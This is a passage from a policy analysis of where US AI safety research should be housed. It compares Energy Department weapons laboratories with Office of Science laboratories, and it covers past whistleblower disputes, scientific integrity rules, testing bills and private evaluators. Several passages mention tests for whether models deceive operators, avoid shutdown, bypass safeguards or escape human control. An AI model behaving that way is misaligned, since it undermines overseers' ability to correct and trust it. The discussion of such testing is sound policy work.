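Both kinds of laboratory also contribute to the government's Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched it in November 2024 with ten of the Energy Department's laboratories, the Defense Department and other agencies. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

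Office of Science laboratories, like the weapons laboratories, take part in national-security testing of AI. *PNNL Joins the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce* (2024) confirms that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was one of the ten Department of Energy laboratories on the taskforce. At least two other Office of Science laboratories must have joined, because only seven of the department's 17 laboratories belong to other offices.

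The taskforce's members are supposed to develop tests together and look for dangerous abilities in advanced models, in areas that include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and threats to infrastructure. The taskforce is part of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Leading American AI companies have since agreed to let the government test models before release, but officials have not disclosed the details.

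NIST's announcement of the TRAINS taskforce, updated in May 2026, describes its members, subjects and aims but includes no test scores or methods. A laboratory scientist could therefore do important safety work for TRAINS and have nothing to show other researchers. It is easy to justify keeping the answers to a nuclear weapons test secret, but harder to justify withholding a basic description of how the taskforce decides that a model is too dangerous. Other researchers could use that description to find mistakes in the taskforce's approach.

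### Who publishes, and who pays

The weapons laboratories publish AI safety research. Los Alamos published a more complete record of its biology experiment than Argonne did of its demonstration, and Livermore scientists have worked openly with universities on jailbreaks and trustworthiness. But these publications are an incomplete record of the laboratories' work, because tests for TRAINS or the NNSA can remain secret.

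Counting papers would not settle which kind of laboratory does more AI safety research. Livermore would get credit for TrustLLM even though Kailkhura was one of dozens of authors. The count would also depend on whether a fluid dynamics benchmark or an essay on cyber conflict qualified as AI safety research. It might leave out the year that NNSA staff spent testing Claude, because Anthropic published the main public account. Livermore also has more than twice as many staff as Berkeley, so more papers would not necessarily mean that it gave the subject more attention.

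Office of Science laboratories can also have security sponsors. Oak Ridge gets part of its budget from the NNSA and the Defense Department, and its AI security centre works closely with military and homeland security agencies. But not all of its AI research is military. SciTrust names no security sponsor and was free to report that Oak Ridge's own model performed badly.

Some of the weapons laboratories' AI work does not depend on weapons programmes. A civilian energy office sponsors Stormbreaker, and the National Science Foundation helped pay for the jailbreak defence. Los Alamos and Livermore funded their most open projects from their flexible laboratory-directed research budgets, so those studies depended on managers who were willing to spend the money on them.

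## What happened when laboratory findings were unwelcome

No AI safety study at either kind of laboratory has yet led to a well-documented dispute with the government. The best evidence of how laboratories and officials treat unwelcome views comes from older arguments about a laser weapon, nuclear disarmament and low doses of radiation. In each case, a specialist disagreed with more powerful people and later complained of retaliation.

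### The X-ray laser at Livermore

In the 1980s Livermore was trying to build an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Supporters of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative hoped it could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Roy Woodruff, who ran nuclear weapon design at Livermore and later its defence systems work, thought two colleagues were promising the government too much.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, later reviewed the laboratory's records. Its report, *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), traces the dispute to December 1983, when Edward Teller, a founder of Livermore, wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth. Teller claimed that results from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Six days later, Woodruff drafted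 a correction that changed the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement" and explained that important physics experiments had to come before any engineering.

A year later Teller wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze that a much more powerful design, Super-Excalibur, could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force with a single device the size of an executive desk. The design was still mostly theoretical, and nobody had tried it in a nuclear test. In another draft letter, Woodruff called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely".

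Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, said he preferred that Woodruff not send either letter, and Woodruff sent neither. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". He objected to the second letter because it discussed funding, which the laboratory was supposed to negotiate through the Energy Department. Woodruff followed his suggestion to speak to Nitze in person, and they talked for about two hours in February 1985, but Woodruff left nothing in writing. He never got to put his case to the national security adviser, who had received a similar letter from Teller, or to the director of the CIA, whom Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had briefed.

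Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985. In April 1987 he filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran Livermore, accusing Batzel of reprisals. The Energy Department asked George Dacey, a former president of Sandia, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore, to investigate his claims about the laser. Both understood the work well, but neither was much of an outsider. They found that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken as individuals, not for the laboratory. Foster reported that the officials did not feel misled. Dacey concluded that Batzel was entitled to ask Woodruff not to put his objections in writing, although the record would have been more complete if Woodruff had done so.

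GAO then found that Livermore's official statements, including some of Woodruff's own, were similar to most of the claims he had objected to. In January 1984, for example, he had told Keyworth that two of the three test measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The Livermore scientists GAO interviewed disagreed about whether Teller and Wood had been accurate.

This weakened Woodruff's case but did not settle it. GAO compared the two sets of statements without judging whether either was correct, and it did not examine his grievance. Some figures in Wood's CIA briefing came from test results that Livermore later found to be wrong. Woodruff's successor, George Miller, told GAO that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not. In an earlier review, GAO (1986) had described the laser as a research programme with many unresolved issues.

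Representative Pete Stark called the 1988 report inaccurate, misleading and biased, and asked GAO to retract it. GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989). The United States never turned the laser into a working weapon.

An AI researcher could easily end up in Woodruff's position. A senior colleague might write to Washington that a model was ready to help design warheads. If the laboratory's director then allowed only a spoken correction, the written record would contain only the optimistic claim.

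### An article about eliminating nuclear weapons

James Doyle, a political scientist, had worked at Los Alamos since 1997. On his own time he wrote "Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons?", which argued that the risks of keeping nuclear weapons far outweighed any stability they brought. His lawyers, Mark S. Zaid, P.C. (2014), attached most of the documents in his case to an appeal they sent to the Energy Secretary.

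On 29 January 2013 Diana Hollis, of the Los Alamos classification office, cleared Doyle's article for unlimited release. The journal *Survival* published it within days, and congressional staff asked the laboratory whether it contained secrets. Dan Gerth, the laboratory's chief classification officer, decided that part of it was classified. At a meeting on 7 February, four classifiers, including Doyle, judged the article unclassified, but Gerth's decision stood. Officials at the Energy Department and the State Department later reviewed the article and agreed with Gerth.

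In his complaint, Doyle said the laboratory cancelled his work travel and put him on unpaid leave for a day. He also lost his Q clearance for 30 days and his clearance for intelligence material altogether. He argued that Los Alamos had released the same or similar information in other publications without punishing their authors.

The NNSA dismissed the complaint in January 2014, and the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals upheld the dismissal on 24 June. The office rejected one of the NNSA's reasons, that Doyle had lost his protection by revealing classified information. It held that this exclusion applied only to secrets revealed while making a protected complaint, and Doyle had revealed his in a journal. But it held that "a debatable assertion that an official misapplied classification guidance" did not disclose a substantial violation of the law. The case therefore ended without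 a hearing on whether Los Alamos had punished him for his views.

Los Alamos laid Doyle off two weeks later, on 8 July. The laboratory said that it lacked funding in his area of expertise and that the decision had nothing to do with his writing. Mark S. Zaid, P.C. replied that Doyle was the only person in a group of 50 to lose his job. The layoff came a day after journalists at the Center for Public Integrity asked the NNSA about the article. The timing supports Doyle's suspicion, but nobody has produced a document in which a manager cites the article as the reason.

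The laboratory had conducted its own inquiry into the classification dispute. According to a *Los Angeles Times* column attached to the appeal, the investigator, David Clark, found no violation of Doyle's intellectual freedom but called the classification guidance "vague and confusing". Four officials had found nothing secret in the article and two had later disagreed with them, and Clark asked how many opinions an employee was supposed to get.

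The lawyers' best argument was that an executive order forbids officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment. They said Doyle had never had the chance to gather evidence of such a motive, and asked the Secretary to send the case back for a proper investigation.

### A briefing on low doses of radiation

Noelle Metting was a federal official at the Office of Science's headquarters, not a laboratory employee. From 2001 she managed a research programme on the health effects of small doses of radiation, such as those from medical scans. By 2014 her superiors had decided to close the programme and spend the money on other biology research. Members of the House introduced a bill to keep the programme.

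When congressional staff asked for a briefing, Metting's superiors discussed by email how to use it. The House Science Committee's *U.S. Department of Energy Misconduct* (2016) reproduces the emails. Julie Carruthers, a senior adviser, wrote that if the goal was "to squash the prospects of Senate support", Metting's supervisor, Todd Anderson, might be better at "staying on message". On the morning of the briefing, Anderson told Metting to remove a slide about using the research to plan evacuations.

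At the briefing on 16 October 2014, Metting answered the staff's scientific questions at length. When they asked whether the new National Academies study that the bill called for would be appropriate, she said that in her opinion it would, according to *Testimony of Noelle F. Metting, Sc.D* (Metting, 2016). Carruthers and Anderson afterwards accused her of lobbying, and the three argued.

Anderson took the programme away from Metting within two weeks. In December he proposed to dismiss her for "Insubordinate Defiance of Authority" and "Inappropriate Workplace Communication", partly because she had not kept to the office's talking points. Steven Binkley made the final decision to dismiss her in May 2015. He then led Advanced Scientific Computing Research, the programme most likely to fund an AI safety study at an open laboratory. Metting appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent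 agency that hears federal employees' cases. The department settled just before the hearing in November, and she returned to work in a different office in December, seven months after losing her job.

The committee's staff concluded that managers had withheld information from Congress, retaliated against Metting and broken a law against lobbying by officials. The department defended closing the programme. Sharlene Weatherwax, who ran the department's biological research, testified that the programme had cost more than $250 million without producing results strong enough to change the standard model of radiation risk (Weatherwax, 2016, *Testimony of Associate Director Sharlene Weatherwax*). At the hearing, she said that the briefing was meant to explain her office's priorities, and she denied moving the programme's money into President Obama's climate plan (Thomas, 2016, *House Republicans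 Accuse DOE of Manipulating Briefing to Derail Radiation Research Legislation*). Anderson told investigators that he had acted against behaviour he could not ignore as a manager, and that he did not think anyone had really held information back.

The emails make part of that defence hard to believe. Weatherwax testified that she had no intention of discouraging a Senate bill, but she had told Anderson in writing to brief the Senate's staff "so they don't develop their own bill". The finding that officials broke the law is less certain because it came from the committee's Republican majority staff, not a court. In *Opening Statement*, Beyer (2016), the senior Democrat on the oversight subcommittee, agreed that the department had "badly mishandled" the case. But he did not consider Metting a whistleblower, and he complained that the majority had never formally interviewed her.

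The bill passed the House but not the Senate, and the programme closed in 2016. Its scientists had been free to publish throughout, but Metting's superiors tried to control the advice Congress received about whether to fund more research. An official managing a small AI safety programme could face the same pressure even if every scientist at Berkeley could publish freely.

### The Commerce Department's AI testers

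A more recent example is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which runs the TRAINS taskforce and has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally.

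The centre had also lost two directors since April. The government fired the first after only days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In August, Congress began asking why the centre's reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped.

Critics fear that the White House could change or tone down findings to please technology companies. Others told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

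Nobody has identified a result that officials suppressed, and a tiny organisation without a permanent leader might publish less for ordinary reasons. Either way, outside researchers can no longer see or check the centre's work. The Commerce Department's scientists also have fewer protections to appeal to than before. McKenzie (2026) reported in September, in *Science Agencies Pull 'Political Interference' Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies*, that Commerce and the National Science Foundation had removed references to political interference from their policies.

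### Protection for whistleblowers

Most laboratory scientists work for contractors, so they cannot use the board that heard Metting's appeal. They rely mainly on a regulation, 10 CFR Part 708, which applies equally at Berkeley and Los Alamos. The current text in the government's online code, eCFR's *Protected conduct*, lets them complain of retaliation for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to certain people, including department officials, members of Congress and their employer.

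The disclosure has to concern a substantial violation of the law, a substantial and specific danger to health or safety, fraud, gross mismanagement, gross waste, or abuse of authority. The regulation also protects people who refuse to do illegal or dangerous work. If the department accepts a complaint, its Office of Hearings and Appeals investigates and can hold a hearing. The office can order the contractor to reinstate the employee.

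The regulation would help with some AI disputes much more than others.

| What the scientist does | Likely protection under Part 708 |
|---|---|
| Tells Congress that an AI system gives dangerous advice to reactor operators | Good, because the danger is specific and serious |
| Tells the department that a manager falsified a model's test results | Good, because this would be fraud |
| Publishes a paper showing that the laboratory's own model often gives false answers | Poor, because publishing a paper is not a report to one of the listed people |
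| Tells a manager that the laboratory should spend more on AI safety | Poor, because this is a disagreement about priorities |

A scientist with an unwelcome result would therefore be safer reporting any danger to the department or Congress before publishing. Doyle's case suggests that the report should also identify a clear violation or danger. He had told his managers about a "possible" violation, and the NNSA used that word against him.

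### The scientific integrity rules

The department's scientific integrity policy covers more of what researchers do but is harder to enforce. The version adopted in January 2024 barred staff from suppressing, altering or unduly delaying findings for reasons such as "political purposes", according to *DOE Updates Scientific Integrity Policy* (Taylor, 2024). In May 2025, President Trump's executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science" required agencies to return to the policies they had at the end of his first term, and then to revise them. The order's title refers to nine principles, including transparency and unbiased peer review.

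In July 2025, DOE replaced the 2024 policy. The department's plan for carrying out the order, DOE (2025), describes the new policy as having the same content as one from January 2017. The new policy still covers everyone at the 17 laboratories, including contractors' employees. They may publish their findings and give personal opinions on related policy, as long as they do not claim to speak for the government. Nobody may ask them to change the record of their findings.

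The replacement no longer mentions political purposes or undue delay. Leaving out politics may matter little, since a ban on suppressing findings for any reason covers political reasons. Leaving out delay matters more for AI, because a manager could hold back test results for a year and release them after the company had withdrawn the model. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Not So Happy Anniversary* argues that the return to older policies weakened protection across the government and removed it in some agencies.

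DOE added more detailed rules on 5 August 2026 in *Scientific Integrity* (2026), also called Order 411.2A. The order again forbids staff to suppress or alter findings, or to intimidate others into doing so. It also forbids them to suppress alternative scientific opinions, a rule that might have helped Woodruff.

The order says very little about what happens when someone breaks these rules. Staff must have "access to a process" for raising concerns, but the order includes no deadlines, investigator or remedy. The department's scientific integrity official can give advice or help the two sides talk, but has no power under the order to make a laboratory publish a paper. The section for contractors is a single paragraph requiring them to comply. As with other directives, the NNSA can adopt its own version.

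### How secrecy limits an appeal

Both the policy and the order forbid using classification to suppress scientific results. An author who suspects such suppression faces practical difficulties that other complainants do not. Because Los Alamos had classified Doyle's article, he could not discuss it with his lawyer, even though anyone could read it on the journal's website. Nothing in the appeal confirmed or denied which article it was about.

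The department that wants the information kept secret also decides whether it is secret, and the author must keep protecting the information while challenging that decision. Showing the disputed passage to an uncleared expert or a journalist could be a new offence. The current version of Part 708 also excludes a complaint if the author reveals a secret while making it (eCFR).

Suppose Los Alamos tested a model the NNSA was already using and found that it gave designers confident but wrong answers about warheads. Reviewers might have good reasons to classify the details, but doing so would also spare the agency embarrassment. The researchers could appeal within the department or go to members of Congress through secure channels, but they could not show the evidence to other AI researchers. A Berkeley team would seldom face this problem because it could not run such a test.

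### Comparing the two kinds of host

Two of these disputes took place at weapons laboratories, one at the headquarters of the Office of Science and one in another department. None took place at an Office of Science laboratory, so the cases cannot show how Berkeley or Argonne would treat an employee with an unwelcome result. They also cannot show how often disputes happen. Los Alamos clears roughly 10,000 or more documents a year, and one article that led to a serious dispute is little evidence of how the rest were handled. If a scientist at either kind of laboratory quietly dropped a study, there would be no complaint to find.

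The cases are better evidence of the methods managers and officials can use. Batzel tried to control what reached the government, as did Metting's superiors, and a manager at any laboratory could do the same. Having an article classified after its release is a risk mainly for people who work near nuclear secrets, so it is much more likely at Los Alamos than at Berkeley, with Oak Ridge somewhere in between.

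Metting got a job back and Doyle's complaint failed, but they had different means of appeal, so the outcomes do not show that the Office of Science treats its critics better than NNSA does. Metting had a union representative, and the department settled when an independent board was about to hear her case. Doyle had to complain to the agency that oversaw his laboratory, and then to another office in the same department. A scientist employed by the University of California at Berkeley would normally have to use the same process as Doyle.

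## Proposals for housing AI safety research in the laboratories

Since 2024, members of Congress and outside groups have proposed several ways to give the Energy Department's laboratories a formal role in AI safety. None of the bills has become law. Most of the proposals concern government tests of the most powerful commercial models, and only one would have paid for a large research programme.

### Testing companies' models at the Energy Department

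Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the broadest testing bill in September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up a programme to evaluate AI systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. At the 30% efficiency assumed earlier, Frontier would need more than eight months to train such a model, running nothing else. The bill would therefore cover the leading companies' models but not the small research models that laboratories and universities train.

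Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model parameters on request. A company that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The ban would apply only to companies that failed to cooperate, so a company that cooperated could release a model even if it had failed every test.

The programme would cover much of what safety researchers study, including whether models deceive their operators or try to avoid being shut down. But the testing would be classified, and so would the independent assessments the Secretary would arrange where feasible. A university group without clearances would probably be unable to take part. The company would get a formal report and Congress would get annual recommendations, but the department would not have to publish either.

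The bill does not mention the laboratories, so the Secretary could choose any of them. Classified testing would favour the three weapons laboratories and perhaps Oak Ridge. The bill also authorises no money, so the work might have to compete with existing programmes for funds.

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on the bill in September. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and President Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

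A narrower bill, the ATOMIC Act, would take a similar approach to nuclear risks alone. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would direct the NNSA to set up a programme, according to AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026). Of the proposals, it comes closest to choosing the weapons laboratories, although its sponsors refer to the national laboratories in general.

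Under the proposed ATOMIC Act, testers would check whether a model revealed sensitive nuclear information, bypassed its safeguards or behaved deceptively. The bill would apply to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, and would protect their trade secrets (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). Congress would receive a report within a year and annual updates for the rest of the seven-year programme.

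An aide to Maloy told Deseret News (2026) that testing the largest developers' models would effectively test smaller developers' models too, because many smaller developers train theirs on the larger models' answers. This is doubtful, because a developer can copy a model's knowledge without copying its refusals. The bill went to the House Science Committee, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026), and will also lapse in January.

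### The 2024 research bill

The Department of Energy AI Act, which Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced in July 2024, would have done the most for research. The original version (U.S. Congress, 2024) called for research on "AI risks, reliability, safety, trustworthiness, and alignment", and defined alignment as research that aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

The bill covered both kinds of laboratory and called for classified and unclassified data platforms. Laboratories would have competed to host at least eight AI centres, each with at least $30 million a year for five to seven years. That minimum is about 45 times the interpretability team's $667,000 a year. But the centres were mainly meant to speed up the use of AI in science, energy and national security, so a safety team would have had to compete for a share of the money.

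A laboratory employee would have run each centre, and the Energy Secretary would have coordinated them. Papers would presumably have gone through the host laboratory's release review, so a centre at Berkeley could have published more easily than one at Los Alamos.

A Senate committee rewrote the bill in November 2024, but it never became law. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) lists it as defunct and puts its cost at $2.4 billion a year for five years. A 2024 House bill took a more civilian approach, listing the Office of Science and several energy offices, but not the NNSA, among the offices to involve in AI research.

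### A public scale of hazards

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy outline from November, would give the laboratories a smaller but more public job. They would work with NIST and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to sort AI models into hazard levels and decide what safeguards each level needs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, and the government would publish them within six months.

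The outline bases its scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities, which depend largely on how much radioactive material a site holds. Inspectors can measure that amount, but nobody has a comparable measure of how likely an AI model is to escape human control, so six months looks optimistic for that part of the scale. Developing one would be a good open research project for either kind of laboratory.

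Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, with full access to their models and facilities. The laboratories would not control the findings about individual models, and the outline includes no commitment to make those findings public. It has no legislative text yet for Congress to vote on.

### Executive Order 14409 and the role of outside assessors

The government already has an arrangement for testing AI models, but it largely bypasses the Energy Department's laboratories. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies can then voluntarily give the government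 access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The order does not name the Energy Department, but a related memorandum directs the Energy Secretary and several defence and intelligence officials to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that this could include joint testing and research. It also describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety towards AI security, which would favour a laboratory that studies cyber attacks over one that studies why models deceive people.

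Outsiders can see very little of how the order works. The White House finished the voluntary framework in August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), but had still not released it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody independent could then catch a mistake. The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluation standards. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing the trusted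 partners.

The federation's plan, which remains a proposal, does not include any Energy Department laboratories, although almost all of them have the same legal status as the candidates. The federation chose centres that already work with the agencies carrying out the order. It also argues that these centres can be impartial because they do not depend on AI developers for money. The department's laboratories would find that harder to claim while they accept help from AI companies under Genesis.

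### Congress turns to the Commerce Department

As of December 2026, the leading bills in Congress would put AI testing in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations. Unlike the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, all three would let the government block a dangerous model.

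Maloy and Jacobs sponsored both the ATOMIC Act and the SAFE AI Act. The bills suggest a division of labour in which the NNSA would test for nuclear risks and Commerce would handle other risks. Commerce already draws on the laboratories through the TRAINS taskforce, and could still pay them to help.

| Proposal | Laboratories involved | What the public would see | Who would control the results |
|---|---|---|---|
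| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any, though classified testing favours the weapons laboratories | Nothing guaranteed | The Energy Secretary |
| ATOMIC Act | Probably the weapons laboratories | Perhaps the reports to Congress | The NNSA and the Energy Secretary |
| 2024 Department of Energy AI Act | Both kinds | Probably papers from the open centres | The host laboratories and the department |
| November 2026 framework | Both kinds could contribute | The hazard scale | Federal agencies and examiners |
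| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | None owned by the Energy Department | Criteria for choosing trusted partners | The NSA and other cleared agencies |

### The case for the weapons laboratories

Supporters of the weapons laboratories can point first to the sites' security. Anyone who stole the parameters of an advanced model could run it without its developer's safeguards. According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, FBI officials warn that China and other states are targeting American AI companies, and OpenAI has reported breaches of its internal systems. Livermore and Los Alamos have guards, isolated networks and long experience of protecting secrets from foreign governments.

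But a copy at Los Alamos does not protect the original at the company, and it gives thieves a second target. CSIS adds that some AI work at the laboratories takes place on less protected systems outside the classified networks. A hacker looking for commercial AI secrets there might also learn something about nuclear work. American officials could mistake the theft for an attack on the nuclear weapons programme and respond much more forcefully. CSIS thinks this prospect might deter some attackers, but relying on it would be dangerous. Researchers could avoid moving the parameters by testing the model on the company's premises.

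The weapons laboratories' nuclear expertise is harder to replace. The NNSA's work with Anthropic showed that cleared specialists could help a company build a safeguard without giving it any secrets.

That argument applies to only a small part of AI safety. A weapons designer has no special advantage in working out why a language model gives false answers, and many of the researchers who have one would struggle to get access to Livermore, particularly since the 2025 ban on some foreign citizens. The NNSA could lend its specialists to a few sensitive projects without hosting the whole field.

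Defence money also looks steadier, because the NNSA's budget is growing while the administration wants to cut the Office of Science. But *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* (U.S. Code, 2025) restricts the NNSA's AI spending to its nuclear security missions from fiscal 2026 onwards.

A test for dangerous nuclear knowledge would clearly qualify. A study of false answers might qualify if the NNSA used a similar model in its own work. The Los Alamos biology experiment would be harder to justify. The laboratory paid for it partly with laboratory-directed research money, and it is unclear whether the limit covers such money raised from NNSA programmes. If it does, the weapons laboratories could lose the source of funding for their most open AI safety work.

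The law also allows an agency outside the Energy Department to use the weapons laboratories for a long-term national security AI programme if it pays the full cost and does not interfere with nuclear work. The Commerce Department, for example, could pay Los Alamos to test AI models, but the funding would be only as stable as Commerce's budget.

### The case for the Office of Science laboratories

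Access for outside users would make an Office of Science laboratory's findings easier to check. A university team that doubted Argonne's findings about an open-weight model could apply for time on the same supercomputer and repeat the experiment. At Livermore, the team would need a partner on the staff, and it might have to seek one in the group whose work it wanted to check.

However, open competitions have not yet brought much AI safety research to these machines. The competitions might also become less open if Congress passed the GATE Act or the department applied Genesis vetting to every user. A company with a valuable closed model might be reluctant to share it with a laboratory that has many outside users. Berkeley could address that concern by keeping company models on a separate system, but few outsiders could then check the results.

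Another advantage of the Office of Science is that its proposals are peer reviewed, which is rare for weapons funding. A programme manager who disliked a safety proposal would have to explain rejecting it in favour of weaker ones.

Reviewers have their own preferences, though, such as INCITE's for very large calculations. Peer review also happens mainly before the work begins and when a journal considers the paper, so it cannot keep a manager from stopping a study in between. The Office of Science could reduce these problems by holding a separate competition for small safety projects and requiring each winner to publish a final report.

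The best argument for housing AI safety research in the Office of Science laboratories is that they expect researchers to publish. A manager at Berkeley would have to find a reason to suppress an unwelcome finding, while one at Los Alamos could do it by not approving the paper.

But some safety results are dangerous to publish. A paper that explains exactly how to get past a model's safeguards could help attackers before the company fixes the problem. The Argonne team that wrote hostile test questions left its complete prompts out of the published paper for this reason. A host that publishes by default needs a quick way to find the few details it should withhold, and Berkeley lacks the weapons specialists to do this for nuclear subjects.

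### Splitting a project between the two

An Office of Science laboratory could do the research and ask a weapons laboratory to check only the dangerous parts. Suppose a team at Lawrence Berkeley wanted to remove knowledge useful for building nuclear weapons from an open-weight model without removing the rest of its knowledge of physics. The team could work from published science and agree in advance with Lawrence Livermore on which kinds of results would need a hazard review.

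When the paper was ready, cleared specialists at Livermore would have 30 days to read the text, code and data. They could object only to particular passages and would have to record the rule behind each objection. They could not reject the paper for its conclusions or for embarrassing the NNSA. If the authors disputed an objection, a senior official outside the NNSA could settle it.

It would be harder to decide what should happen if Livermore missed the deadline. If the paper described a way to get past a chatbot's safeguards, the team could publish it. Nuclear secrets would still be illegal to publish even if the review was late, so those cases would have to go to a more senior official with their own deadline. A paper could still get stuck, but a named official would be responsible for the delay.

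The "no comment" policy also makes it difficult to ask an uncleared author to remove a single sentence, because the author could guess that it was both secret and correct. Livermore might have to remove a whole section to hide which sentence was secret. It could reveal less by reviewing every paper on an agreed list of subjects, so that a review would not suggest that a paper contained anything secret.

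Reviewers would also have more to fear from releasing a secret than from holding up a harmless paper. The department could partly correct this by publishing how many papers Livermore reviewed each year, how long the reviews took and how often Livermore asked for changes. Oak Ridge's cleared staff could handle some of the reviews, which would keep those reviews under the Office of Science, but the staff might need help with questions about weapons design.

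The work could also start at an Office of Science laboratory and move to the weapons laboratories. Argonne could develop a method for measuring whether AI helps people with difficult technical tasks, using harmless topics, and publish everything. Los Alamos could then apply the method to classified nuclear questions and publish only a broad result. Livermore could repeat the test with its own questions, much as it and Los Alamos already review each other's warhead assessments. Outsiders could check the method, and a second group of specialists could check the classified work.

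A joint project would need to be funded carefully, because the law that limits the NNSA's AI spending still allows work for agencies outside the Energy Department that pay the full cost, but the Office of Science is part of the department. Livermore could probably justify a review for nuclear secrets as part of its own mission, but it might find it harder to justify lending NNSA computers to Berkeley for general safety research, even if the Office of Science offered to pay.

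### What AI companies allow private evaluators to publish

Other organisations could also host this research, and some private evaluators already have better access to closed models than most laboratory scientists are likely to get. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees, on terms set out in October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

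In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Anthropic's terms look better for METR, because they rule out a veto and describe the permitted redactions as narrow. OpenAI's terms bring in more organisations, so the public does not have to rely on one group's judgement. But a problem outside the agreed scopes could go unexamined, and "confidential information" could cover a lot. Under either company's terms, evaluators could protect readers by marking every redaction and stating whether it affected their conclusions.

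A national laboratory could ask for the same rights as METR before agreeing to study a closed model. At Berkeley, the company's redactions would probably be the main limit on what the paper could include. At Los Alamos, the paper would also have to pass the laboratory's release review, so readers might not know whether the company or the government had removed a passage.

Demand for outside evaluators is likely to grow. The White House's superintelligence task force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues report. The task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Companies may find private auditors easier to hire than national laboratories, which need the Energy Department's approval for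 outside work. The laboratories would have the clearest reason to take part in tests that need nuclear expertise, security clearances or a very large public computer.
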